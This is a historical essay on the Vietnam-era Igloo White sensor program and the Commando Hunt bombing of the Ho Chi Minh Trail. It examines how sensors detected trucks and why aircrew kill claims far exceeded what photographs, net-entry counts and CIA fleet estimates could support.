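# Why automated sensing and targeting programs overstated their accuracy in past wars

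## What were Igloo White and the Vietnam progress metrics?

Igloo White was a United States military program that monitored the Ho Chi Minh Trail during the Vietnam War, using air-dropped sensors, relay aircraft and a computer center in Thailand. The trail was the network of roads and paths through southern Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its war in the South. From November 1968 to March 1972, the Air Force used the data in seven bombing campaigns called Commando Hunt, which mainly targeted trucks. Seventh Air Force, the command that ran the campaigns, reported how many trucks its crews had destroyed or damaged. In 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee said the latest year's total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). American officials judged the war by several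 figures, including the truck count, a count of enemy dead and a monthly score for every hamlet in South Vietnam.

### The trail and the bombing of the North

The Geneva Conference of 1954 had divided Vietnam into a communist North and a South that depended on American support. In May 1959 the government in Hanoi created the 559th Transportation Group to carry weapons to the insurgents in the South. Its porters at first kept to the Vietnamese side of the mountains, but after a South Vietnamese patrol found weapons they had dropped, the group moved its main route west into Laos. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history of the campaign, follows the Ho Chi Minh Trail from bicycles and pack animals to the heavy truck traffic that began in 1965. By then it had parallel roads, so drivers could go around stretches that bombs had closed. A North Vietnamese general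 put the trail's eventual length at about four thousand miles of roads, rivers and paths. The historian John Prados, cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2005), put it at about twelve thousand, possibly because he and the general were counting different things.

From May to September the southwest monsoon turned the trail's roads to mud, so most trucks moved between November and April. From 1966 they drove mainly at night, much of the way under jungle canopy or trellises that road crews covered with fresh branches. Because Laos was officially neutral, the United States sent no regular ground troops to hold the trail and did not publicly admit to bombing it until March 1970. Small reconnaissance teams crossed the border in secret, but American officers had to observe the traffic mostly from the air.

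The first American attempt to cut off the supplies was Operation Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam, which began in early 1965 and lasted three and a half years. President Lyndon Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, at first hoped it would break Hanoi's will. Planners later looked for a type of target whose loss would cripple the war effort, and in 1966 they tried oil. Analysts reported the destruction of 80 percent of the storage facilities at the port of Haiphong, and Nalty's account gives no reason to doubt this figure. But fuel stayed in the big tanks only briefly before going to small camouflaged dumps, and the fighting in the South continued as before.

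In a *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* of 14 October that year, McNamara told the president that the bombing had neither significantly affected infiltration nor cracked morale in Hanoi. Attack sorties had risen from about 4,000 to 12,000 a month within a year, but he wrote that the road network could lose a third of its capacity and still meet the needs of the communist forces in the South, even if the fighting doubled.

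### McNamara's barrier

McNamara already had in mind an alternative that Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, had proposed in January 1966: a line of mines and barbed wire across the infiltration routes. He asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the Pentagon through the Institute for Defense Analyses, to study it over the summer. Their design relied far more on electronics than Fisher's. Deitchman, a participant, recalled in *An Insider's Account* that he and five of the Jasons worked out the basic design in a single afternoon.

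The resulting study by Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues (1966), *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier*, proposed placing acoustic detectors every mile or so along each road that trucks could use. Patrol aircraft would listen to them around the clock and call in strikes with cluster bombs, while other aircraft scattered some twenty million tiny mines a month. The scientists estimated the operating cost at about $800 million a year. They also expected the North Vietnamese to sweep the mines, shelter from the strikes and fool the sensors, perhaps within a few months, so the system would need constant improvement.

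Their summary also warned that it would be "difficult for us to find out how effective the barrier is" unless the enemy visibly changed his routes. Supplies already on their way would hide any effect for some time, and estimates of how much was moving were so uncertain that a real reduction might not be noticeable.

McNamara set up a task force to build the system without waiting for the opinion of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Most senior commanders disliked the system. In a December 1966 telephone call, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces, he told Johnson that they were "philosophically" against static defense.

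The plan had a manned half in South Vietnam and an electronic half in Laos. Marines were to build the manned half, a line of strongpoints, wire and minefields across the narrow neck of the country, just below the border with the North. North Vietnamese artillery stopped the work early in 1968, after four bases had been built. Only the electronic half went into full service.

Even that half began with an incomplete trial. In December 1967 the Air Force tested the sensors against trucks south of Mu Gia Pass, one of the main entrances to the trail, and found that they could locate convoys precisely enough for aircraft to attack. A second test, against soldiers on foot, had barely started when the North Vietnamese surrounded the Marine base at Khe Sanh, and the sensors went there instead. They helped defend the base against troops massed in the open around a fixed point. It remained unknown whether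 they could find men walking down a jungle trail, and the campaign that followed was overwhelmingly against trucks.

The working system had four parts. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors beside the roads, including microphones that hung in the trees and seismic detectors that buried themselves in the soil. Relay aircraft circled overhead day and night to pass on the signals, which were too weak to reach Thailand on their own. At Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand just across the Mekong from Laos, an Air Force unit called Task Force Alpha ran the Infiltration Surveillance Center, where computers stored the signals and analysts decided which of them meant trucks. Jet fighter-bombers, bombers and gunships then attacked the trucks, and the gunships had by far the best reported results. Gunships, above all the AC-130, were transport planes with side-firing guns and their own night sensors,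 and they found most of their targets themselves.

### Seven campaigns and their price

Johnson stopped the bombing of North Vietnam on 1 November 1968, which freed several hundred aircraft a day for Laos. Commando Hunt I began on 15 November. The odd-numbered campaigns (I, III, V and VII) covered the dry seasons and were much more intense than the even-numbered ones, which covered the rainy seasons. The stated aim was to reduce the flow of supplies and tie down the men who kept it moving, and nobody in charge promised to stop the traffic altogether. Commando Hunt VII ended when North Vietnam invaded the South on 30 March 1972 and the aircraft had to shift to the battlefield. The center's computer shut down at the end of that year.

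There was already reason for caution about what bombing the trail could achieve. Van Staaveren (1993), in *Interdiction in Southern Laos, 1960-1968*, the companion official history, describes officials in 1967 who thought the earlier air attacks in Laos were taking an unremitting toll of men and supplies. But opposing forces built up steadily during the bombing, and in January 1968 they besieged Khe Sanh and then launched the Tet offensive, a wave of attacks on the cities of South Vietnam.

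Nalty, drawing on a 1971 Senate subcommittee report, puts the cost of the electronic barrier at $1.68 billion for surveillance equipment such as sensors and computers, plus $450 million for laser-guided bombs and aircraft modifications. Running it cost about $200 million a year, but he also writes that operating costs eventually at least matched the two billion spent on setting it up. Five years at $200 million is only half of that, so the larger total must include expenses that the annual figure leaves out. In 1966, McNamara had told Johnson to expect both halves of the barrier to cost about $1 billion, though he did not say over what period.

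### Numbers in a war without front lines

In a conventional war, most people can follow progress on a map. This was not possible in South Vietnam, where the enemy could strike almost anywhere and then vanish. A quiet month might mean that the enemy had lost too many men to fight, or that he was waiting for a better moment. A HistoryNet review of Gregory Daddis's book *No Sure Victory* puts this difficulty at the center of the Army's troubles. The Army collected what was easy to count, whether or not it measured progress. According to an essay on the History News Network, officers also relied on numbers because few of them knew the language or the society, they could grasp numbers, and their civilian and military superiors were pressing them to report progress.

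McNamara's memorandum of October 1966 shows the limits of measuring progress by the number of enemy killed. He called the large number killed the "one thing demonstrably going for us" and put it at more than 60,000 a year, even after allowing for exaggeration. Although the count was rising, he conceded in the same passage that the enemy could more than replace those losses and showed no sign of breaking. Pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under government control, had if anything gone backward.

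Four such measures matter here. The body count was the reported number of enemy dead. The Hamlet Evaluation System was a computerized monthly rating of how far the government controlled each hamlet. It was based on reports about security, governance and economic life that American advisers wrote in every district, according to a participant's recollection in Small Wars Journal. The truck count was the number of vehicles that aircrews reported destroyed or damaged on the trail, some 46,000 over four dry seasons. Throughput was the estimated tonnage that left southern Laos for South Vietnam and Cambodia. Analysts compared it with input, the estimated tonnage that had entered southern Laos.

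Throughput was the closest of the four to what the commanders wanted to know, and the hardest to observe. A gunner could see a burning truck and record it, but analysts had to infer what supplies failed to reach the South because of the fire.

### Four things "accuracy" can mean

An officer who called Igloo White accurate might have meant that it detected something on the road and identified it correctly, that the strike hit the target, or that the strike achieved its purpose. Success at one of these steps is poor evidence of success at the next.

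A hypothetical truck carrying three tons of rice drives south from the passes on a January night in 1971. It shakes the ground enough to set off a sensor string, a line of seismic detectors along the road. Wind, thunder and animals, notoriously frogs, also set off seismic sensors, so the analyst at Nakhon Phanom has to decide what caused the signals. They come one after another down the line at about the speed of a truck, so he correctly identifies the source as a truck.

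Even when sensors correctly detected and identified a truck, a jet could miss it, and the truck's rice would still be on its way. Brigadier General William Evans, the Air Force's special assistant for sensors, told reporters in 1971 that ground sensors could not fix the position of each truck, so crews covered a whole zone with area weapons.

Suppose instead that a gunship hits the truck's engine with a shell. The driver has already run for cover, as drivers on the trail did, because Hanoi valued their skill and knowledge of the road. Before dawn a work gang moves the rice to another truck, and a Soviet factory later supplies a replacement vehicle at little cost to North Vietnam. The crew can honestly report a hit, but the rice still reaches the South, two days late.

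The chain can also fail at the first step, finding the truck. Major General Alton Slay, who ran operations at Seventh Air Force in the last dry season, thought a laser-guided bomb was almost certain to hit a truck once someone had found it, but that finding it was usually the hard part. A strike may also have some effect without hitting anything. Bombs that miss can hold a convoy under the trees until morning, or force Hanoi to keep thousands of laborers on the road to fill craters. A count of wrecked trucks would leave out these effects, so the gap between hits and effect doesn't show that the count always overstated the campaign's success.

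Judging the accuracy of these programs requires ground truth, which is knowledge, independent of the system being judged, of what was at the target and what happened to it. Ground truth makes it possible to calculate two ratios that describe how well a system finds targets. Precision is the share of flagged targets that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that the system flags.

On a hypothetical night, 100 trucks use the trail and analysts flag 80 movements, each as a single truck. Sixty are trucks, and the other 20 are rain, animals or a tape recording of engine noise, which Nalty mentions as a trick the North Vietnamese could use. Precision is 60 out of 80, or 75 percent, and recall is 60 out of 100, or 60 percent. If the analysts lower their standard and flag 200 movements, they may catch 95 of the trucks, which raises recall to 95 percent but lowers precision to 47.5 percent.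 Either figure alone can make the system look good. Neither measures whether strikes hit trucks or reduce traffic. If strikes on the original 80 movements wreck six trucks, 94 of the 100 still get through that night.

To check precision, someone has to visit the flagged places, or photograph them in time, and see what is there. Checking recall requires counting the trucks that the system never flagged, including those on roads without sensors, and the Air Force did not know where all the roads were.

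## How did the sensors find trucks, and how much did they miss?

Igloo White detected trucks by the timing of signals from a string of sensors. A storm shakes the whole string more or less at once, but a truck sets off the sensors one after another, at intervals that give its speed and direction. Operators called this series of signals a sequence. In November 1969 the Air Force began a method called Commando Bolt, which used sequences to aim bombs at trucks that pilots could not see. Major Philip Caine's *Igloo White, July 1968-December 1969* (1970), written for the Air Force during the campaign, describes the procedure in detail.

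### One truck on a Commando Bolt road

If the rice truck of January 1971 were on a road near Ban Karai Pass, another main entrance to the trail, it would shake the ground as it approached the first sensor in a string. The sensor would transmit a short code identifying itself, up to six times a minute. A relay aircraft would pick up the code and pass it to Nakhon Phanom. Most strings had three to six sensors, but Commando Bolt needed eight to twelve.

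There the computer counts each sensor's signals minute by minute. It updates a screen every minute, and every five minutes it prints a sheet covering the last forty minutes. If the string includes a microphone, a specialist can listen in and have the computer print a letter in place of the count: T for truck, A for aircraft, V for voices. From a balcony in the control room, an intelligence officer interprets the signals and a fighter pilot directs the strike.

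Suppose the sensors are half a mile apart. A truck passes the first at 10:10 p.m., the second at 10:13 and the third at 10:16. It has covered a mile in six minutes, so its speed is 10 miles an hour. The team picks a bombing point beside the seventh sensor, two miles past the third. At that speed the truck needs twelve minutes to get there, so the team calls for the bombs to land at 10:28. On the screen, a marker that Caine calls a "worm" moves along a map of the road at the calculated speed.

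The lead aircraft is usually an F-4 jet that finds its position by loran, a navigation system that compares the arrival times of radio signals from ground stations. It drops cluster bombs, which scatter bomblets over a strip about 3,000 feet long that extends 1,100 feet to each side of the aiming point. So to be hit, the truck has to be within 1,500 feet of that point along the road when the bomblets land.

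If the truck slows to 8 miles an hour after the third sensor, it will have gone only 1.6 miles by 10:28, leaving it about 2,100 feet short of the bombing point and some 600 feet outside the pattern. The remaining sensors give the team a chance to notice, since the truck reaches the fifth at 10:23:30 instead of 10:22. A new calculation puts it at the bombing point at 10:31, so the team can delay the strike or tell the pilot to drop short. But the display grouped signals by the minute, so an early estimate could easily be two minutes off, and a truck at 10 miles an hour covers 1,760 feet in that time.

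Bombing errors added to these problems. In tests with ordinary loran sets, half the bombs fell more than about 150 meters from the aiming point, an error that a wide pattern of bomblets could compensate for. In the 1970–71 dry season the F-4s bombed from 15,000 feet, and their wing asked to go up to 17,000, arguing that the extra height reduced accuracy little or not at all. Task Force Alpha objected that it clearly reduced accuracy and that crews saw less of what they had hit.

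Aircraft and trucks also had to be in the area at the same time. On some nights trucks passed a string of sensors when no aircraft was available, and on others several jets circled but no trucks came. A crew that ran out of time bombed a fixed target that Task Force Alpha had chosen for the day.

### What the sensors missed

A sequence of sensor signals could come only from a road that already had sensors. A committee at Task Force Alpha met daily to decide where to put them, based on terrain, tree cover and free radio channels. At first, the American ambassador in Laos also had to approve each string. The available channels and codes limited the number of sensors. The first generation transmitted on 31 channels with 27 codes each, enough for 837 sensors. The third, which replaced the earlier ones by February 1971, had 32 channels with 64 codes each, enough for 2,048.

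Seventh Air Force estimated in April 1971 that sensor strings covered only 3.5 percent of the roads in Laos that vehicles could use, a network of thousands of miles, according to Project CHECO's *Igloo White, January 1970-September 1971*. The strings may have detected a much larger share of the trucks, because a string at the mouth of a pass can register every truck that goes through if there is no way around it.

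Trucks could often go around the sensors. The North Vietnamese built one or two miles of new road a day even at the height of the bombing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In February 1971, South Vietnamese troops crossed into Laos in Operation Lam Son 719 and found many roads that were invisible from the air. The planners could not have put sensors on roads they did not know existed. A year later, North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam after driving the length of the trail undetected. These discoveries prove that the system missed traffic, but nobody could calculate from them what percentage it missed.

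Task Force Alpha noticed that more microphones would not have solved the problem. Its staff had tried planting acoustic sensors where they suspected truck parks or depots, but found few uses for them, because by the time photographs and aerial observers had shown that a place justified a string of sensors, the staff already knew whether to bomb it.

On roads that had strings of sensors, finding trucks depended heavily on where the sensors had landed. An F-4 dropped them in daylight, flying straight and level at 550 knots and between 500 and 2,000 feet. At that speed the plane covered more than 900 feet a second, so releasing a sensor a quarter of a second late put it about 230 feet farther along. A camera photographed the ground at release, and analysts used the picture and the sensor's known path of fall to calculate its position to within 40 to 60 meters.

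Sensor placement was accurate enough for trucks but could be too coarse for soldiers on foot. Sensors could detect walking men at 165 feet at best, and rain forest could shorten that range by up to 40 percent, to about 100 feet, so a sensor that drifted slightly off the path would detect nothing. Microphones, as Nalty explains, picked up sound from every direction at distances of up to a kilometer, so an analyst who did not know the local roads might be unable to tell where a noise came from.

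The clearest record of sensors used against men on foot comes from outside Igloo White. In September 1969 the Air Force opened a smaller center at Pleiku, in the highlands of South Vietnam, to watch for infiltrators crossing from Cambodia. In a year its operators reported 4,178 valid targets. Artillery fired 938 missions in response and aircraft made 11 strikes. The known results were six enemy soldiers killed, two bunkers destroyed, and a rifle, two grenades and a rucksack captured. According to Project CHECO, the artillery took twenty minutes on average to respond, and small groups had moved on by then. Nobody could go into the jungle to count bodies, so six is a minimum. Nobody checked the 4,178 detections either, so they were "valid" only in the operators' judgment.

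Until the Air Force corrected its maps with loran photographs, map errors could make the coordinates sent to a pilot useless even when the detection was correct. Nalty reports errors of several thousand meters on the standard charts of southern Laos. For a week in October 1970, B-52s bombed about 1,600 feet from their aiming points near Ban Karai Pass because the target charts were wrong.

Sensors also failed early. Just before the bombing of the North stopped in November 1968, aircraft planted 69 "long life" sensors north of the border and then ten more, and most lasted less than a month. First-generation sensors could not be switched off, so they kept occupying their channels even when they were no longer needed. Later models saved their batteries by staying silent until the center called them, but operators then had to guess when the trucks would come and might miss a convoy that passed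 at an unexpected hour.

Much of the sensor signal was lost on the way to the center in Thailand. Caine gives a loss of 40 to 60 percent in the early system, caused by radio interference, faulty relay equipment and overloading at the center. The loss had fallen to about 17 percent by early 1969. Some of the interference came from American aircraft escorting B-52s over Laos, which blocked sensor signals when they jammed enemy radars. In 1968 operators were puzzled by periods of apparent quiet on the trail until they traced them to this jamming. It happened again in the 1970–71 season, usually for minutes at a time but once for an hour and a half. Project CHECO treats that season's losses as an inconvenience, which seems fair, since few channels were affected and the command replaced them.

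It is harder to establish how much the North Vietnamese did to blind or fool the sensors. After sensors suddenly failed in 1968, the Americans suspected tampering and began scattering mines around the sensor strings. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes soldiers driving animals up the trail and hanging buckets of urine in trees to mislead a sensor that detected people by smell. Prisoners told interrogators that staff at the way stations warned them to walk quietly, whisper, and cut firewood instead of snapping it. They were to burn any sensor they found, stab it with a bayonet, or turn it over.

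Those instructions suggest that the infiltrators thought the devices were microphones, although the most common type detected vibration. They apparently did not know that sensors switched themselves off when tilted. But all the prisoners were foot soldiers who had not worked on the truck routes, so the interrogations do not show what drivers and road crews knew.

The recordings also suggest that people improvised countermeasures. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes one in which a sergeant orders a man up a tree to fetch a microphone's parachute, because the sergeant wants the cloth to make his girlfriend a dress. In another, which the Air Force played to a Senate committee, a work gang fells a tree to get at a sensor and the tree lands on them. Both recordings are evidence that the microphones worked and that people who found them could disable them.

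### How well the operators read the signals

Operators had to judge how many trucks had passed from the number, strength and duration of the signals on a printout. They also needed to know how each sensor tended to behave and the layout of the road. Around Khe Sanh in early 1968, American bombs and shells set off so many sensors that operators could not log all the signals and had to devise ways to filter out those caused by American fire.

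The first Air Force history of the program had rated the operators' readings as less than optimal. In November 1969, analysts at Seventh Air Force compared the operators' truck counts with what forward air controllers, the airmen who guided strikes from light aircraft, had seen on the same roads. The figures were very close, though the operators tended to overcount slightly in large convoys. Caine concludes from this that the system was accurate. The comparison is decent evidence that operators could count the trucks in a convoy that was really there.

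The comparison cannot support a broader conclusion because it depended on trucks that a controller had seen. It provided little evidence about sensor sequences that no truck had caused, and none about trucks that both the sensors and the controllers missed. The command that published the campaign's results had also assessed its own performance.

A better but very small test took place in January 1970. Three OV-10 observation planes flew over two specially planted strings of sensors, carrying a portable receiver called Portatale that let the navigator read the signals directly. In ten days they logged 31 sequences. Crews checked 15 of them, mostly through a night scope, and saw 31 trucks. They struck 13 and reported 11 destroyed. This is the closest thing in the record to a check of precision, because crews followed the signals to the spot within minutes.

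The published results do not show how many of the 15 sequences led to empty road. The 16 that nobody investigated might have been worse, and the sensor strings were new and placed for the trial. Task Force Alpha decided against equipping the wider fleet with Portatale because a navigator watching the receiver could not also search the road, and because later use had brought results it considered unspectacular.

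In the spring of 1971, Task Force Alpha tested a sensor that detected the electrical noise of gasoline engines, planting 44 of them beside strings of sensors it already trusted. About 80 percent of the activations matched a sequence on the neighboring sensors. Task Force Alpha attributed most of the mismatches, about 12 percent of activations, to diesel vehicles, which the new sensor could not detect, and the remaining 8 percent to false alarms from weather and lightning. It inferred this breakdown from the sensor readings, and nobody went to see whether diesel trucks had been there.

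The same trial tested the sensors over truck parks, using microphones to check them. Operators heard trucks 6 percent of the time when they switched on microphones at random, and 50 percent of the time when they did so only after an engine detector had gone off. This saved a great deal of effort, as Project CHECO reports, but half the alerts were not confirmed by ear. Some of the trucks may have stopped their engines or been out of the microphone's range, so the false-alarm rate may have been below one half.

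### How little of the bombing followed the sensors

In Commando Hunt I, the first dry season, Task Force Alpha directed many of the strikes itself. Caine writes in one place that sensor information helped locate 15 percent of the trucks aircraft struck, and in another that it played a part in about 25 percent of those destroyed or damaged. By either figure, crews found most of the trucks without it. The sensors helped more in finding fixed targets such as truck parks and storage areas, which analysts could locate from weeks of traffic.

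In April 1969 control of the strikes moved to a command post aboard a C-130 transport. The center detected far more trucks than its staff could report by radio, so they passed on only the most promising. In Commando Hunt III, the next dry season, an estimated 40 of every 1,000 sequences reached the C-130, and about five went on to a forward air controller or a strike aircraft. The trucks that crews reported hitting as a result made up less than 1 percent of all those they reported hitting in southern Laos.

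Commando Bolt was meant to close this gap, but crews could seldom see what they had hit. Up to mid-January 1970, nobody had observed the results of 64 percent of its fast-jet strikes. On the night of 11 January, the jets made 23 attacks, and the crews reported four fires and one silenced gun. Later photographs showed 19 destroyed trucks, but nothing tied them to those attacks. Crews of slower propeller aircraft, who could bomb by eye, reported destroying or damaging 21 percent of their targets over two weeks, before weather and antiaircraft guns ended their part in the program.

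The figures for the following season, Commando Hunt V, are larger but no easier to interpret. Between October 1970 and April 1971, crews made 2,586 Commando Bolt strikes on moving trucks and reported 338 trucks destroyed, about one for every eight strikes. They also reported 1,460 secondary explosions and fires. Task Force Alpha noted that weather had completely hidden the results of nearly 40 percent of such strikes during a largely overlapping period, so its analysts and those at Seventh Air Force considered the crews' reports conservative.

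They may have been right about the strikes that nobody saw. If those strikes destroyed trucks at the same rate as the observed ones, the total would be about 560 trucks, or roughly one for every five strikes. But this estimate assumes that the observed kills were real, which was hard for a crew to judge at night from 15,000 feet, and there was no second measure to check them against.

On 1 October 1970, a separate advisory service began letting operators at Nakhon Phanom radio truck movements directly to gunships, fighters and forward air controllers throughout southern Laos. Crews were skeptical at first and often failed to report the results of tips. By March 1971 the Air Force considered the service fully working. In March and April, operators passed about 30 percent of sensor sequences to aircraft. Crews who received them reported 1,885 trucks destroyed and 398 damaged, a fifth of the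 total reported for southern Laos in those months.

The sensors probably account for some of the rise from under 1 percent to 20 percent, but part of it must come from better record-keeping, since crews had begun to note which attacks followed a tip. The larger problem was that there was no comparison group. Gunships were good at finding trucks on their own and patrolled the busiest roads anyway. If a gunship hunting alone reported nine trucks a night and one following advisories reported ten, the advisories would have added one truck, but the tally would credit them with all ten.

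The Air Force acknowledged in its own account of the campaign that nobody knew how many trucks the same crews would have found without sensor advisories. The command could have found out by withholding advisories on randomly chosen nights and comparing the trucks reported per sortie with those on other nights. Simply comparing crews that received advisories with crews that didn't would have been misleading, because an advisory got through only when an aircraft was nearby and not already busy with other trucks.

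Major General William McBride, who commanded Task Force Alpha when it began work, praised its ability to track trucks in near real time. The comparison with the controllers' sightings and the Portatale flights partly support him, at least for roads with working sensor strings. Slay, whose job at Seventh Air Force was to turn detections into strikes, doubted that anyone could show that Commando Bolt had destroyed a single truck. Their opinions are compatible, because McBride was talking about finding trucks and Slay about destroying them.

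The sensors could not settle Slay's doubt either. They registered something useful only if a truck was inside a string of sensors when the bombs fell, and after an attack the operators had trouble telling the bombs from exploding cargo or from enemy activity on the road. If the signals continued for some time, the center might recommend another strike, but it never recorded a sensor reading as confirmed damage.

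## How far did claimed truck kills exceed what independent checks could support?

Slay's doubt concerned one method of bombing, but the published totals covered every aircraft that attacked trucks in southern Laos. Seventh Air Force compiled those totals from kill claims, which crews reported before anyone else had looked at the target. In Commando Hunt I, crews claimed 4,356 trucks destroyed and 1,653 damaged. The count for Commando Hunt III was 9,982 by May 1970, including 6,294 destroyed, and 10,032 in the final report. In Commando Hunt V, crews claimed 16,226 trucks destroyed and 4,700 damaged, a total of 20,926. These three campaigns accounted for most of the 46,000 claims over the four dry seasons.

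AC-130 gunships accounted for about 85 percent of the increase in claims between Commando Hunt III and Commando Hunt V, as their own claims rose from 3,384 to 12,741. In Commando Hunt V, they flew 9 percent of the sorties against trucks and made 61 percent of the claims. They averaged 9.7 claimed trucks per sortie, compared with 0.3 for the F-4s. A large difference is believable because a gunship could circle a truck and keep firing. But if gunship crews misjudged what their shells did, the error would have a large effect on the season's total.

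### Photographs

During Commando Hunt III, fighter and gunship units sent the coordinates of their truck kills directly to the 460th Tactical Reconnaissance Wing, which photographed the sites as soon as it could. Between December 1969 and June 1970 the wing received 2,575 requests covering 4,747 claimed kills. It obtained good photographs of most of them and confirmed 171 kills, or 3.6 percent of those claimed.

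That percentage is slightly unfair to the crews, because the 4,747 include kills that the wing never photographed well. If the wing had good pictures of barely more than half, or about 2,400 kills, it confirmed about 7 percent of those. The true confirmation rate for photographed kills lies between the two figures.

The wing's commander, Colonel James Tilton, knew that a real wreck might not appear because some coordinates were wrong, the North Vietnamese dragged damaged trucks under the trees, and other trucks had burned beneath heavy foliage. Even allowing for this, he told Seventh Air Force that the program should have produced "a much higher confirmed success rate." Photographers had as much trouble confirming kills in Commando Hunt V.

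The photographs therefore set a minimum of 171 wrecks, since an empty stretch of road does not prove that a truck survived. To estimate the total, the Air Force needed to know how often the photographs would show a wreck that was there. It could have found out by placing wrecked trucks at known points under similar trees and counting how many the interpreters spotted. If they found one in four, the 171 confirmations would imply about 700 kills. For all 4,747 claims to be right, the program would have had to miss more than 96 of every 100 wrecks.

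### Trucks that entered Laos and did not return

Trucks destroyed in Laos could not return to North Vietnam, so analysts could compare the claims with net truck entries, the number of trucks detected entering Laos minus the number detected leaving. In May 1970 Pacific Air Forces, the command above Seventh Air Force, did this for Commando Hunt III. Sensors at the entry points indicated at most 2,100 net entries. Crews had claimed three times that many trucks destroyed, and nearly five times that many destroyed or damaged.

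Seventh Air Force replied in June that net entries were not a valid measure of losses. It argued that the North Vietnamese had built so many roads, and used so many that had few sensors, that a substantial part of the traffic had gone undetected. This objection was serious because, according to Nalty, important sensor strings near Mu Gia Pass had failed well ahead of schedule that season, and Lam Son 719 later exposed many hidden roads.

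Suppose the sensors counted 10,000 trucks going south and 7,900 going north, a net entry of 2,100. If they detected only half the trucks in each direction, the true counts were 20,000 and 15,800, and the net entry was 4,200. For the net entry to match the 6,294 trucks that crews claimed to have destroyed, the sensors would have had to miss two-thirds of the traffic in both directions. That is possible, but it is a high miss rate for a system whose operators considered it the best source on enemy traffic.

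The calculation also assumes that the sensors missed the same share of trucks in each direction, and they may not have. In the first 25 days of November 1967, watchers on the ground near Mu Gia Pass counted 343 trucks going north and 242 going south, according to the CIA's *Comments on Ambassador Sullivan's Cable on Air Operation in Laos, November 1967* (1967). These counts imply that about a hundred more trucks left Laos through the pass than entered, even though it was the start of the dry season, when supplies were moving south. Some of the northbound trucks had probably entered by another road. A net count at a few points could therefore be far too high or far too low.

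Double counting was another source of error. Captain Eugene Taylor of Task Force Alpha studied the sensor records for four nights in March 1971 and concluded that at least 40 percent of the trucks counted each night were repeats from that same evening. A truck that stopped for repairs and then moved on looked like a new one. Taylor studied the trail as a whole, so his figure may not hold at the border. If it did, and the sensors double-counted trucks in both directions, the net number entering was lower than the sensors indicated and the crews' claims were further from the truth.

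Analysts repeated the comparison for Commando Hunt V and tried to address Seventh Air Force's objection. Sensors had detected about 4,500 net entries. The analysts added an allowance of 1,500 for trucks that had entered undetected or that the North Vietnamese had drawn from their fleet already in Laos, bringing the total to 6,000. Crews had claimed 20,926 trucks, three and a half times as many. The allowance would have had to be about 11,700 to match the 16,226 trucks claimed as destroyed.

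The fleet in Laos was too small to account for the claimed kills. Nalty reports that when the season ended, Task Force Alpha estimated that the trail's transport units were operating about 3,375 trucks at any given time. If crews had destroyed 16,226 trucks, the North Vietnamese would have lost and replaced that entire fleet nearly five times in under seven months.

Seventh Air Force's objection also cast doubt on its own estimates of the supplies entering and leaving Laos, because those estimates came mainly from the same sensors.

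### How many trucks North Vietnam had

The Senate staff noted that crews in Commando Hunt V claimed more trucks than North Vietnam seemed to own. Yet reconnaissance aircraft were still photographing many thousands of trucks in the North, and others were still driving through Laos. General William Momyer, who commanded Seventh Air Force until 1968, later said that claims were at times twice North Vietnam's inventory.

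A yearly kill claim larger than the enemy's truck fleet is, by itself, weak evidence of overstatement, because a country that keeps importing trucks can lose more of them in a year than it owns on any one day. A proper check starts with the fleet's initial size, adds imports, subtracts claimed losses and compares the result with the fleet's final size.

The CIA's *Evaluation of alternative programs for bombing North Vietnam* (1967) reported that North Vietnam had imported at least 4,400 trucks over 16 months and lost about 3,400 to air attack. The analysts inferred that the fleet had grown by about 1,000, and they put its size at 12,000 to 13,000.

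The CIA discounted pilots' claims when estimating truck losses. It had agreed with the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, to count as lost 75 percent of the trucks that pilots reported destroyed and 25 percent of those they reported damaged, and it called the result "effective losses." In November 1967, for example, crews claimed 531 trucks destroyed and 198 damaged in Laos, and the CIA put effective losses at about 450.

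The analysts discounted the claims because pilots could not always tell a destroyed truck from a damaged one, and two reports sometimes concerned the same truck. The North Vietnamese could also repair trucks or strip them for parts. These are good reasons for some discount, but they do not explain why it should be a quarter for one group and three-quarters for the other. The formula also does not account for crews that fired at something other than a truck.

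A fixed percentage also could not correct for changes in how pilots counted kills, and there were signs of such a change in November. Crews had needed 24 sorties for each truck they claimed in the first ten months of 1967, but only six in November. The share of claimed trucks they called destroyed, rather than damaged, had risen from about half to nearly three-quarters. Good weather and heavier traffic explained part of this, but the CIA also suspected that pilots had changed their standard for calling a truck destroyed. If they had, the estimate of effective losses would rise with the claims, whether or not actual losses did.

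### The sum that did not balance

Four years later, *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (CIA, 1972) still used the same formula. It reduced all claims for Laos and North Vietnam from 1965 to 1971, about 54,000 trucks destroyed and 27,000 damaged, to 47,600 effective losses. It estimated that North Vietnam had imported 36,400 trucks over the same years. On these figures, the fleet should have shrunk by about 11,000 trucks, roughly its entire size early in the war. Instead it had about doubled, from 10,000–12,000 to 18,000–23,000.

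Those figures limit how many trucks could have been lost. If 36,400 trucks arrived and the fleet grew by 6,000 to 13,000, then between 23,400 and 30,400 trucks left it, including those that crashed or wore out. Even after the discount, the CIA's estimate of effective losses was 1.6 to 2 times that number.

The analysts noticed the discrepancy and suggested that their formula might still overstate losses or that they might have underestimated imports. The second explanation is plausible because China supplied about a quarter of the trucks, and its share was an estimate that the two intelligence agencies had agreed on from limited data. The CIA had also raised its import figures before. In December 1967 it thought that about 7,950 trucks had arrived since the start of 1966, but by 1972 its total for 1966 and 1967 was 11,500.

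But to lose 47,600 trucks and end with the fleet the CIA described, North Vietnam would have had to import between 53,600 and 60,600, at least 47 percent more than estimated.

The 1971 figures are especially hard to explain. Effective losses were 15,200 and imports about 4,000, although the CIA expected the import figure to rise as more data came in. By those figures, the fleet shrank by 11,200 trucks. To finish the year with 18,000 to 23,000, North Vietnam would have had to start it with at least 29,000, far more than the CIA thought the country had ever owned. In October 1971 analysts saw about 6,000 trucks in storage parks in the North, the most they had ever counted there. Floods may have kept some of these trucks from going south, but a country that had just lost most of its fleet would be unlikely to have so many idle.

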